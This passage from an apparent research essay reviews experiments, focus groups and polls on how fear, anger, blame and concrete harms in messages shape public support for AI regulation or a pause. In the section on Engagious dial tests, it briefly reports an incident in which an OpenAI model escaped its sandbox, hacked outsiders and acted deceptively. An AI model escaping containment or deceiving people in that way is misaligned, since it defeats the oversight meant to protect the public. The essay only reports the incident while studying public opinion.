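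These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their average estimate was about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and 40 answered just the first. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the change would look larger than it was.

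There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares calculated that the changes in risk estimates were 3,734 times as likely under the hypothesis that best fitted them as under one in which people were equally likely to move up or down. This figure isn't comparable with the Bayes factors above, because Kestin and Soares chose the better hypothesis to match the data. The calculation can't distinguish persuasion from social pressure. The survey was anonymous, but people who had just heard an hour of discussion about extinction knew which answers the speaker would have preferred.

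An earlier test in the United States and the Netherlands, which used news articles and videos about extinction by AI, had the same weakness. According to *Paper Summary*, every participant received the material and answered questions before and after it. Because neither study had a comparison group that saw something else, any change in answers could have come from the message or from answering the same questions twice.

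### Regulation compared with a pause

Of these experiments, only Roniger's has reported results for both a regulator and a pause. It suggests that a warning about catastrophe can increase support for a regulator whether its tone is frightening or hopeful, but that a frightening tone matters more for a pause.

Roniger compared the articles with each other on each policy separately, so the results don't show whether the fear article increased support for a pause more than support for a regulator. The questions also differed. People considered the regulator alongside the FDA, a familiar agency, but read several opinions about the pause before answering. If most of the control group already wanted a regulator, the articles also had less room to raise support for one. A fairer comparison would describe both policies at similar length, with one argument for and one against each.

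The results fit the idea that support for a regulator depends more on confidence in safety measures than support for a pause does. The Doomsday packet reduced confidence in testing, so messages like it might strengthen the case for a pause while weakening one of the main reasons to support a regulator. No experiment has yet followed the same people from reading a message, through a change in confidence, to a change in policy preference.

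Other experiments provide less direct evidence. Hoes and Gilardi asked about a petition for responsible AI development in all but their last experiment, and about AI governance in the second experiment, but their article gives no results for either. Two framing experiments published in *Science Communication* concern support for AI itself. The earlier one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), tested how texts and pictures affected Americans' views on developing, funding and banning AI.

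The later experiment, by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, compared articles about AI's benefits and risks. In *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States* (2025), they concluded that this framing changes support for developing AI. Hou and colleagues cited that work as a reason to expect their Doomsday packet to have an effect. But people can support both development and regulation. Someone may want AI to advance quickly because they expect a regulator to keep it safe, and someone who wants a six-month pause may be happy for work to resume afterwards.

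Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact also raised support for regulation, so a message can do this without mentioning catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst of all the themes. A campaign for an AI regulator may therefore gain little from mentioning extinction, but a campaign for a pause has more reason to mention it, because the case for stopping development depends heavily on how bad the outcome could be.

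### How long the effects last

None of these studies shows an effect lasting beyond the session in which people saw the message. Roniger's participants answered just after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi did not invite anyone back for a later experiment. Hou and colleagues' whole procedure took 38 minutes on average. The Harvard audience answered at the end of the event.

Repeated exposure could make the effects larger, and opposing arguments could erase them. In Roniger's experiment, readers of the fear article saw the view that a pause was unworkable only in the question's short list of opinions. A researcher could contact the same people a month later, show half of them the case against a pause, and then ask everyone about it again.

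## Tests of concrete harms, blame and anger in messages about AI

Roniger and other researchers compared warnings of AI catastrophe with hopeful articles, explanatory texts or no text. Campaign groups often have to choose instead between warning about catastrophe and writing about a harm people can already see, such as a lost job or a data centre that strains the local power supply. There is usually somebody to blame for such harms, so tests of messages about them also give some indirect evidence about anger.

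### The Social Change Lab trial

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, expected anger to matter before it ran its trial on AI. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed five ingredients that decide whether a movement catches on. The first was grievances, and it called anger the most obvious ingredient. The lab then applied for funding through the website Manifund to study why few of the many people who worry about AI do anything about it. It planned to assign people at random to eight conditions covering different harms, such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk, then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition.

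The lab's preregistered trial, from March 2026, included 3,467 British adults. According to a second-hand account, participants read about AI harms and the lab scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

These scores are probably relative. An average of exactly 100 on an ordinary 100-point scale would require every participant to give the highest possible answer, so the lab most likely set the top harm to 100 and scaled the others to match. In that case the index shows the order of the harms but not the size of their effects. Suppose zero stands for people who read about no harm. Scores of 100 and 14 could then mean that the environmental text raised willingness to act by 14 points on some underlying scale and the extinction text raised it by about 2. They could also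 mean increases of only 1.4 and 0.2 points, a difference that a campaign could ignore.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence than a promise to act, but this figure covers everyone, whichever harm they read about. Identifying which text produced signatures would require the rate for each group. With eight groups of about 430 people each, two groups' rates would have to differ by roughly six percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. The petition also asked for regulation in general, so a signature doesn't show whether someone wanted safety tests, liability or a pause.

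According to the same account, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab had proposed randomising only which harm people read about, so the trial almost certainly measured anger without randomly assigning it. Existing resentment of technology companies could therefore explain the link between anger and action.

Action was also associated with how soon the harm seemed likely to arrive and with concern for other people. Like anger, both differ between the topics. Data centres already use electricity and water, and their neighbours are easy to picture, while extinction lies in the future and has no particular victim. A reader could be more willing to act against a data centre for any of these reasons, or because local residents can hope to influence a planning decision.

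News coverage can also change the ranking of harms. The trial overlapped with a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexualised images of women and children, and anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers during the scandal's worst week. The harms might have ranked differently in a trial run a few months earlier or later.

The harms that worry people most don't seem to be the ones they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported early in the year that Social Change Lab research had found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare. The network concluded that warfare was the harm most likely to cause protests. The finding about concern may come from another study, but it doesn't have to conflict with the environment ranking first for willingness to act. Someone may find autonomous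 weapons more alarming than data centres but not know what to do about them.

### When blame changes attitudes but not actions

The lab's later trial on another subject gives a clearer picture of how blame might work. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, assigned about 3,500 British adults to one of five short texts about protest or to an unrelated text. The five texts presented protest as:

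- a basic right under threat
- the target of unfair or disproportionate enforcement
- a method that works, with examples of what it has won
- something everyone could lose, because powers used against one cause can be used against any other
- a target of corporate power, with companies making use of the courts

All five texts improved attitudes to protest rights, and the one on corporate power improved them most. That text is the closest of the five to a message blaming AI companies, and it also made people more willing to act. The text on unfair enforcement also describes a wrong and the people responsible, but it made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did.

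At the end, participants could click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament. Only the text saying that protest works raised clicks, by two percentage points. If the six groups were equal in size, a two-point gap would be statistically significant in a simple comparison only if about 2% or fewer of the control group clicked, so the increase may be due to chance. It does fit the evidence on fear appeals, which also work better when people believe a response will succeed.

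These results suggest that a story about Larkfield's managers ignoring their engineers could turn readers against the company without getting them to sign the petition. Adding that a similar campaign had already forced another company to accept outside tests might win more signatures than describing the managers more harshly. This inference is tentative, because British people have long had opinions about protest and 73% of them think it rarely or never makes a difference. A text showing that protest works corrects that specific doubt, and doubts about AI regulation may be different.

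### Environmental harm and support for regulation

Research on policy views gives some support to the environment's high score in the British trial. In an experiment with 2,142 participants, Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation. Their experiment measured whether a message changes what people want the government to do, which the British index does not.

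People who agree that governments should "regulate AI" may have different regulations in mind. A reader who has just learned how much water a data centre uses, for example, may be thinking of limits on water use. A legislator who took that reader's agreement as support for testing dangerous models before release could be badly mistaken. A survey would have to ask about water permits and model testing separately to rule this out. An environmental message that raised support for both would have changed readers' attitudes to the industry as a whole, but one that raised support only for water permits would be of little use to a group that wants licensing.

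The same comparison would also help show whether anger spreads beyond its original target. In the wildfire experiment by Algan and colleagues, anger at one utility was associated with support for climate policies that had little to do with power lines. Anger at a data centre might likewise spread to AI companies' other activities, but people angry about their water supply may only want it restored.

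### Choosing the best and worst message

In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

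They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which each question shows a few statements and the respondent picks the most and the least compelling. This avoids a familiar problem with ratings, which is that many people asked to rate 18 worrying statements from 1 to 10 give nearly all of them an 8. Each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

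Suppose 100 people see the same four messages, one on each of these themes, and each person chooses the most and least compelling. A simple score for a message is the number of times it was chosen as most compelling minus the number of times it was chosen as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared.

| Theme of message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
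|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores always add up to zero because every question produces one "most" and one "least". The messages could therefore get the same scores whether all of them were extremely persuasive or none changed anyone's mind. The extinction message's score of −0.40 means that people preferred the other three messages. It doesn't show that reading about extinction reduced anyone's support for regulation.

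A score near zero is also ambiguous. A message that 40 people choose as most compelling and 40 choose as least compelling scores the same as one that nobody chooses as either. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers would much prefer the first message.

In the real test, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The other three themes were more likely to be people's last choice, and existential risk came bottom. People made enough choices that the ranking of these 18 messages is fairly secure. The ranking of the themes is less secure, because each theme had only three messages and a single one could shift its average. One mental health message, a one-line story about an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting reality, did so badly that it pulled its theme down. Without it, the theme's average was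 about zero.

Responses varied somewhat by age. In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although their summary describes it as the worst across all groups. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality.

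People's choices in such a test are also guesses about what would motivate them. LSE's *how climate movements can use social media* describes a case in which such guesses were wrong. People said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them more, but when Shreedhar and colleagues tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones did better. So did messages that showed floods nearby and told people what to do instead of asking them.

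The jobs theme may have a similar problem. In focus groups, the Seismic researchers found that people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They might therefore find a message about job losses compelling without taking political action. Job losses came first in the American ranking but scored only 58 in the British trial, which measured willingness to act after reading. This gap is what we would expect if people treat job loss as a private worry, though it could have other explanations, since the two studies used different messages in different countries.

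Extinction still looks like a poor theme for general campaigning. It came last in both studies, although people compared messages in one and said what they would do in the other. But neither study measured support for a pause. In Roniger's experiment, a frightening article about catastrophe raised that support, which could happen even if the same readers would have found an article about their jobs more compelling.

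### Does the thought of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. They focus most on mortality avoidance, an idea from terror management theory. They argue that people made anxious by a reminder of death defend their self-esteem and beliefs, and so play down, avoid or reject the reminder. A bold statement that everyone will die may therefore get attention at first before most people dismiss it.

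If this were the main reason for extinction's low score, other messages about death should have scored low too. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can kill enormous numbers of people, scored higher than those about existential risk, inequality and mental health. Messages about children scored higher still, even though people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had used chatbots heavily. Terror management theory is mainly about a person's own death, so the children's messages may not be a fair test. The result for weapons of mass destruction is harder to dismiss, because an attack could kill the reader.

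Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a historical exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion although it showed death on a huge scale. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, because everyone knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. That explanation is reasonable, but it also makes familiarity the deciding factor, so mortality avoidance explains little.

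Terror management theory can also lead to a different prediction. The paper cites a 1989 article by Rosenblatt and colleagues on how people reminded of death treat those who break or uphold their values. The theory usually predicts that they will treat those who break them more harshly. A reader who believes that companies shouldn't gamble with other people's lives might then react to a warning of extinction by wanting Larkfield punished more severely. A reader who believes strongly in free enterprise might resent the warning instead. The average response could be small even if both groups react strongly.

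There is no direct evidence that frightening messages about AI lead people to dismiss the risk. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article reduced the share of people who rated the risk as extremely low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that it extrapolates these theories from other subjects and that no experiment has shown that they apply to AI. A straightforward test would compare three messages of equal length about the same AI system. One would say that the system could kill everyone, including the reader, another that it could leave humanity permanently powerless but alive, and the third that it could destroy every digital record. If avoiding thoughts of death contributes to dismissal, readers should dismiss the first message most. If they dismiss all three equally, the more likely reason is that the scenarios seem strange.

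The other two explanations concern how strange AI risk scenarios seem. People underestimate exponential growth, in which something keeps doubling, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic. People also find it easier to remember and engage with information that they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and most of the available images of one come from films.

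Search data fit this account reasonably well. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed low from 2021 to 2025, peaking when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023. Searches about AI and suicide rose far more after news of particular deaths, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. But the news covered both the boy's death and his family's lawsuit accusing a company of contributing to it, so either the concrete harm or the blame could have made people look up regulation.

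### From concrete harms to rules about catastrophe

Even if stories about jobs and children attract more people, they may lead to different laws. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public pressure over a narrow harm can produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Outrage about suicides, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protections. An office created to test chatbots on children's accounts could later test whether a model helps people make weapons.

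They also describe how this could fail. A legislature might require age checks on chatbots, declare the problem solved and move on. Companies might portray the subject as a moral panic. Campaigners would have to connect each incident to a wider failure of oversight, so their messages would no longer be only about a child.

Their list of measures doesn't include a pause. A parent who wants chatbots to be safe for teenagers has good reason to support testing and liability, but no obvious reason to stop the development of the most capable systems, which may be unrelated to the chatbot their child uses. If concrete messages mainly increase support for policies that address the concrete harm, a campaign for a pause can't assume that warning about job losses instead of extinction will build support for a pause.

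### A real incident in place of a warning

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 tried to combine the two. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen, which records their reaction to each part of a script. The pro-safety script started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals:

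- testing by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter controls on exports of AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The script for the first round, on July 28 and 29, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, on August 13 and 20, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked outsiders and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. According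 to Engagious, warnings of catastrophe then no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

We would expect this if the familiarity explanation is right. People who can't imagine an AI takeover can imagine a computer break-in, and the story lets them treat a catastrophe as a larger version of something that has happened. The story also has some features of both hospital messages, since it shows a system getting out of control and names the company that was supposed to control it. Participants may have been horrified by the model, by OpenAI or by both, and Engagious doesn't separate fear from anger.

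The two rounds differed in more than the incident. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed listeners who would otherwise have thought so themselves. Listeners mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not accepted about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. People who like the start of a script more may also be more receptive to its end.

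The first script may have failed more because of its messengers than because it was about catastrophe. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies, with about 55,000 people in total, in which scientists and public consensus did more than government and industry leaders to persuade Americans to act in environmental, health and technology crises. Company leaders have an additional difficulty with AI, because someone who hears Altman warn about it may wonder why his company keeps building it. To find out whether a real incident is necessary, a researcher would also need to test a version in which independent scientists give the warning.

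Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name a sponsor, so readers can't tell how much chance affected the results or who had an interest in them. Focus groups are usually small. If each round had included 20 conservatives, the share who found the script convincing would have had to change by roughly 30 percentage points between rounds to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Participants also influence one another, and one visibly horrified person can change the mood of the group. These groups are useful for finding possible reasons why people accept or reject an argument, but not for estimating how many people would.

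The finding on policy is more surprising than the one about Hugging Face. In the first round, people supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, a campaign for incident reporting or safety tests may not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world. The measures again did not include a pause, so the groups don't show whether support for one depends on that belief.

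Objections to regulation were mostly about whether it would work. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was overseeing the regulators.

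### An experiment on blame

None of the AI experiments described here keeps the harm the same and changes only who is to blame, so none can show whether anger and fear lead people to support different AI policies.

The Larkfield story could supply such a test. In every version, a fault would shut down a hospital's computers for nine hours after someone had ignored two warnings about it. The versions would differ only in whether Larkfield's managers, a government inspector or the hospital's own computer staff ignored the warnings. All readers would learn that the accident was foreseeable, so that fact couldn't explain differences in their responses.

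The answers would still need careful interpretation, because each culprit suggests a different remedy. Readers who blame the inspector may want a better agency or a smaller one, and readers who blame the hospital may want rules for hospitals. Support for a pause would be more revealing, because who is to blame has no obvious bearing on how dangerous powerful AI systems are, apart from what the managers' carelessness suggests about AI companies. If support for a pause were highest among people who blamed Larkfield, and stayed highest when every version included the same expert assessment of how careful AI companies are, anger at the company would be a plausible reason.

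A second experiment could vary blame and severity separately, which would show whether a warning of catastrophe works better with a culprit or without one. Each person would read one of four endings to the same story:

| | Nobody at fault | Managers at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Limited danger | No engineer could have found the fault. It could shut down other hospitals' computers. | Managers ignored two warnings about the fault. It could shut down other hospitals' computers. |
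| Extinction | No engineer could have found the fault. In a more powerful system, it could lead to human extinction. | Managers ignored two warnings about the fault. In a more powerful system, it could lead to human extinction. |

Suppose 40% of people support a pause after reading about a limited danger that is nobody's fault, and 43% do when the managers are at fault. If the figures for extinction are 46% and 55%, blame adds 3 percentage points to support when the danger is limited and 9 when it is extinction. A group campaigning for a pause would then do best to use a message with both extinction and blame. If blame instead added 3 points in both cases, the effects of extinction and blame would add up. If blame added nothing to the extinction message, the group could leave Larkfield out of it.

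Finding out which of these is true takes a large sample. A study of about 8,000 people, 2,000 per version, would have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points for blame or for severity. Detecting an interaction of the same size, meaning a 3-point difference between blame's effects in the two rows, would take about 32,000 people. If the interaction were 6 points, as in the example, about 8,000 would be enough. Smaller studies would have little chance of detecting an interaction, so they could easily report that blame and severity work independently even if they don't.

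These versions randomise the text, but researchers would still only measure anger. *Engaging through enraging*, a study of climate change, came closer to randomising the emotion itself. Its first experiment adapted an established method, asking people to give their own reasons for being angry about inaction on the climate and comparing them with a control group. The researchers noted that anger about the climate is associated with action but that there is little evidence that it causes action, which is also true for AI.

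A version for AI could ask one group to write about what makes them angry about AI, a second about what frightens them, and a third about what they did yesterday. The experimenter would provide no facts about any company, but people would still recall facts of their own. Someone who remembers a chatbot's effect on a friend, for example, has recalled a reason for regulation as well as a reason for anger. These facts would differ from those in the Larkfield story, however. If anger increased support for liability and fear increased support for a pause in both the writing task and the story, the pattern would be harder to attribute to the details of either.

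Researchers could also test two versions of the Larkfield story, one in which the chief executive apologises to the hospital and one in which he tells it to buy better computers. The insult should make readers angrier without changing the accident, the warnings or the company's payments. It may also suggest that he will be careless again, so the researchers would ask readers how likely they think another accident is. If the insult raised anger and support for liability but didn't make readers think another accident was more likely, that would be fairly good evidence that anger itself increased the support.

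Each study should end by giving participants something to do, preferably with more than one choice. For example, they could see two real petitions, one to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause and one for a pause, and sign either, both or neither. A single petition for "AI regulation" would not separate support for liability from support for a pause, which is the difference that matters most here.

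## What surveys show about fear, anger and AI policy

People in message experiments have feelings about AI before they read the messages, and polls are the main evidence of how common those feelings are. But most polls ask about concern, which differs from fear and anger. A concerned person thinks something could go badly but may be calm about it. Anxiety is unease about what might happen, fear is a reaction to a more definite threat, and anger usually has a target.

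The wording of a survey question greatly affects how worried people appear to be about AI. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 80% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, with similar levels in every age group, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In the survey for Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), conducted at about the same time, only 42% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said AI made them anxious, and 31% said it made them angry.

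### Anxiety and anger

Gallup surveyed 1,572 people between 24 February and 4 March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). Respondents said how much they agreed with statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me" and ended with an emotion. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed. The earlier figures come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

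| Emotion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | About the same | 42% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |

Anger rose by nine points while anxiety stayed level, so the two emotions can change separately in a whole population as well as in an experiment. Researchers could not have detected this difference with a single question about negative feelings.

Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that worse prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger. The share of young workers who thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits did rise over the same year, from 37% to 48%. But poor job prospects should make people anxious too, and anxiety didn't rise. Perhaps young people have become surer about whom to blame, although the survey didn't measure this.

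Among people who never use AI, 59% were angry and 60% were anxious, compared with 18% and 28% of daily users. Using AI may reassure people, or angry people may refuse to use it. Anger among daily users didn't change significantly, but the survey included only about 350 of them, so it could have missed a rise of several points.

Anger among older Americans is harder to judge, because pollsters have mostly asked them about other reactions. In June 2026, 61% of 1,690 adults agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI", according to Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026). That is well above Gallup's 42% for young people, but Verasight offered no neutral answer, so people with no strong feeling had to agree or disagree. In the same poll, 48% were excited about what AI could do for their lives, so at least 8% of people were both anxious and excited,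 allowing for rounding.

### What people fear

In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents and warnings from inside the industry, several pollsters asked about AI's gravest risks. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a poll by the news outlet Politico. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) followed on 30 September. Jain (2026) had asked a similar question just before the summer in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

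| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that AI will make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | September, over 2,000 adults | How large is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

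None of these questions measures fear. Landymore's headline calls Americans "terrified", but the poll measured how likely they thought a disaster was. The results also don't show that belief in extinction more than doubled over the summer, because thinking there is a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity is a much weaker view than thinking it likely will.

Jain found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off that list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Some of them may care a good deal, although Jain's title says they "don't care". They may still put rising prices first because prices hurt them now and they can imagine a government acting on prices. That would fit the theories that people act on a threat only if they see a remedy.

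People also disagree about where the danger comes from. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents causing harm on their own. People in the larger group already have a culprit in mind, such as a criminal or a hostile government, and could be angry at that culprit without blaming AI companies. A message blaming those companies would have to redirect that anger.

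### Regulation, slowing down and pausing

Large majorities support regulation almost regardless of how pollsters word the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the same share of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China.

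Support for safety standards is so high that an experiment measuring only this support could easily find no difference between the effects of a text that frightens people and one that angers them.

Support for a halt varies much more with the wording of the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about an immediate pause. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress (Common Dreams, September 2026).

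| What people were asked to support | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A pause until guardrails exist, and a ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over two-thirds |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| A pause, because AI is now advanced enough to need one | Politico, September 2026 | 48% |
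| Stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |

The Quinnipiac option uses the word "stop" but describes a pause, since work could resume after an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute asked about a similar pause, yet the Quinnipiac option got less than half the support. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac let people choose among four options. Another 47% chose slowing down, so they weren't counted as supporting a pause even if they would accept one. If three-quarters of them would say yes to a pause when asked about it alone, total support would be about 65%, close to what the Future of Life Institute found.

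That group's own survey suggests such people exist. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both.

The 30% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people prefer a halt to the alternatives, and the two-thirds is closer to how many would tolerate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from the network's September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That describes what people prefer and doesn't mean that most would oppose a temporary halt.

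The conditions attached to a pause also matter. Most people would expect a safety evaluation to finish eventually, but a very capable system may never be proven safe. The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a permanent ban, so voters who liked only one of them could not say so.

Voters divide along party lines more over a pause than over safety rules. The AI Policy Institute found majorities in both parties for mandatory standards. In the Politico poll, 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue for the sake of AI's benefits. Trump voters were split almost evenly, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

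Researchers who test messages about a pause would benefit from asking about it both as a yes-or-no question and as a four-way choice. A frightening article might make a pause acceptable to people who already want to slow down. The yes-or-no question would detect that change, but the four-way choice might not.

### Which attitudes go with which policies

People who expect harm from AI are more likely to want regulation, but many optimists want it too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Pessimism could lead people to want rules, but seeing the government do little could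 also make them pessimistic.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, tried to separate overlapping influences of this kind. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023 and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. The probability of each answer depends directly only on the variables whose arrows lead to it, called its parents:

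P(all answers) = product over all variables of P(variable given its parents)

A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data without making the diagram too complicated, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows appeared consistently. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate.

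The second result is less informative than it sounds, because calling the planned rules too lenient already comes close to saying that AI needs legal requirements. The arrows also don't establish causes. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions in advance, for example by not letting opinions about AI influence political orientation.

To measure each variable's importance, they used the Sobol index:

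Sobol index = variance of average support between groups ÷ total variance of support

The index can be tiny even when the difference between groups is large enough to be useful. Suppose half of the population fears that AI will become uncontrollable, and 95% of that half support legal requirements, compared with 85% of the other half. The variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The index is about 0.03, so fear would account for only about 3% of the variation in support, despite the ten-point difference.

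The German survey included a question about whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable. People who agreed may have been expressing a belief more than an emotion, as when people say they fear it will rain. The survey had no question about anger, so the network can't be used to compare the two emotions.

Perceptions of risk were also associated with policy preferences in a much larger study. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

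People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety appeared in every country except China, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The preference for putting safety first was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, thought its consequences unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally. The appraisal-tendency framework links uncertainty to fear, so this pattern fits the idea that frightened people want protection. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured opinions about AI, not emotions, and an angry person can also find AI risky. They randomised the features of the proposals, none of which included a pause. They can therefore conclude that putting safety first increased support, but not that finding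 AI unpredictable made anyone favour it.

### Punishing companies

If anger makes people want to punish, questions about fines should come closer to measuring its effects. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against efforts to block state AI laws. They described five failures and asked whether the company responsible should face major financial penalties.

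| What the AI system did | Support for major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for heavy fines is almost equal in the top three cases, although one involves a single death and the others could endanger many people. Perhaps support stops rising once a harm is serious enough, because about 30% of people wouldn't choose heavy fines however serious the harm. The power plant result also complicates the idea that people want prevention for catastrophes and punishment for ordinary misconduct. People seem to want punishment as much when a system is out of control as when a chatbot harms a child, at least when the question is about a company's liability.

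Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment about candidates for Congress. Each person learned one candidate's party and one position on AI, then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting what would change their vote. The experiment also varied the policy but not voters' emotions.

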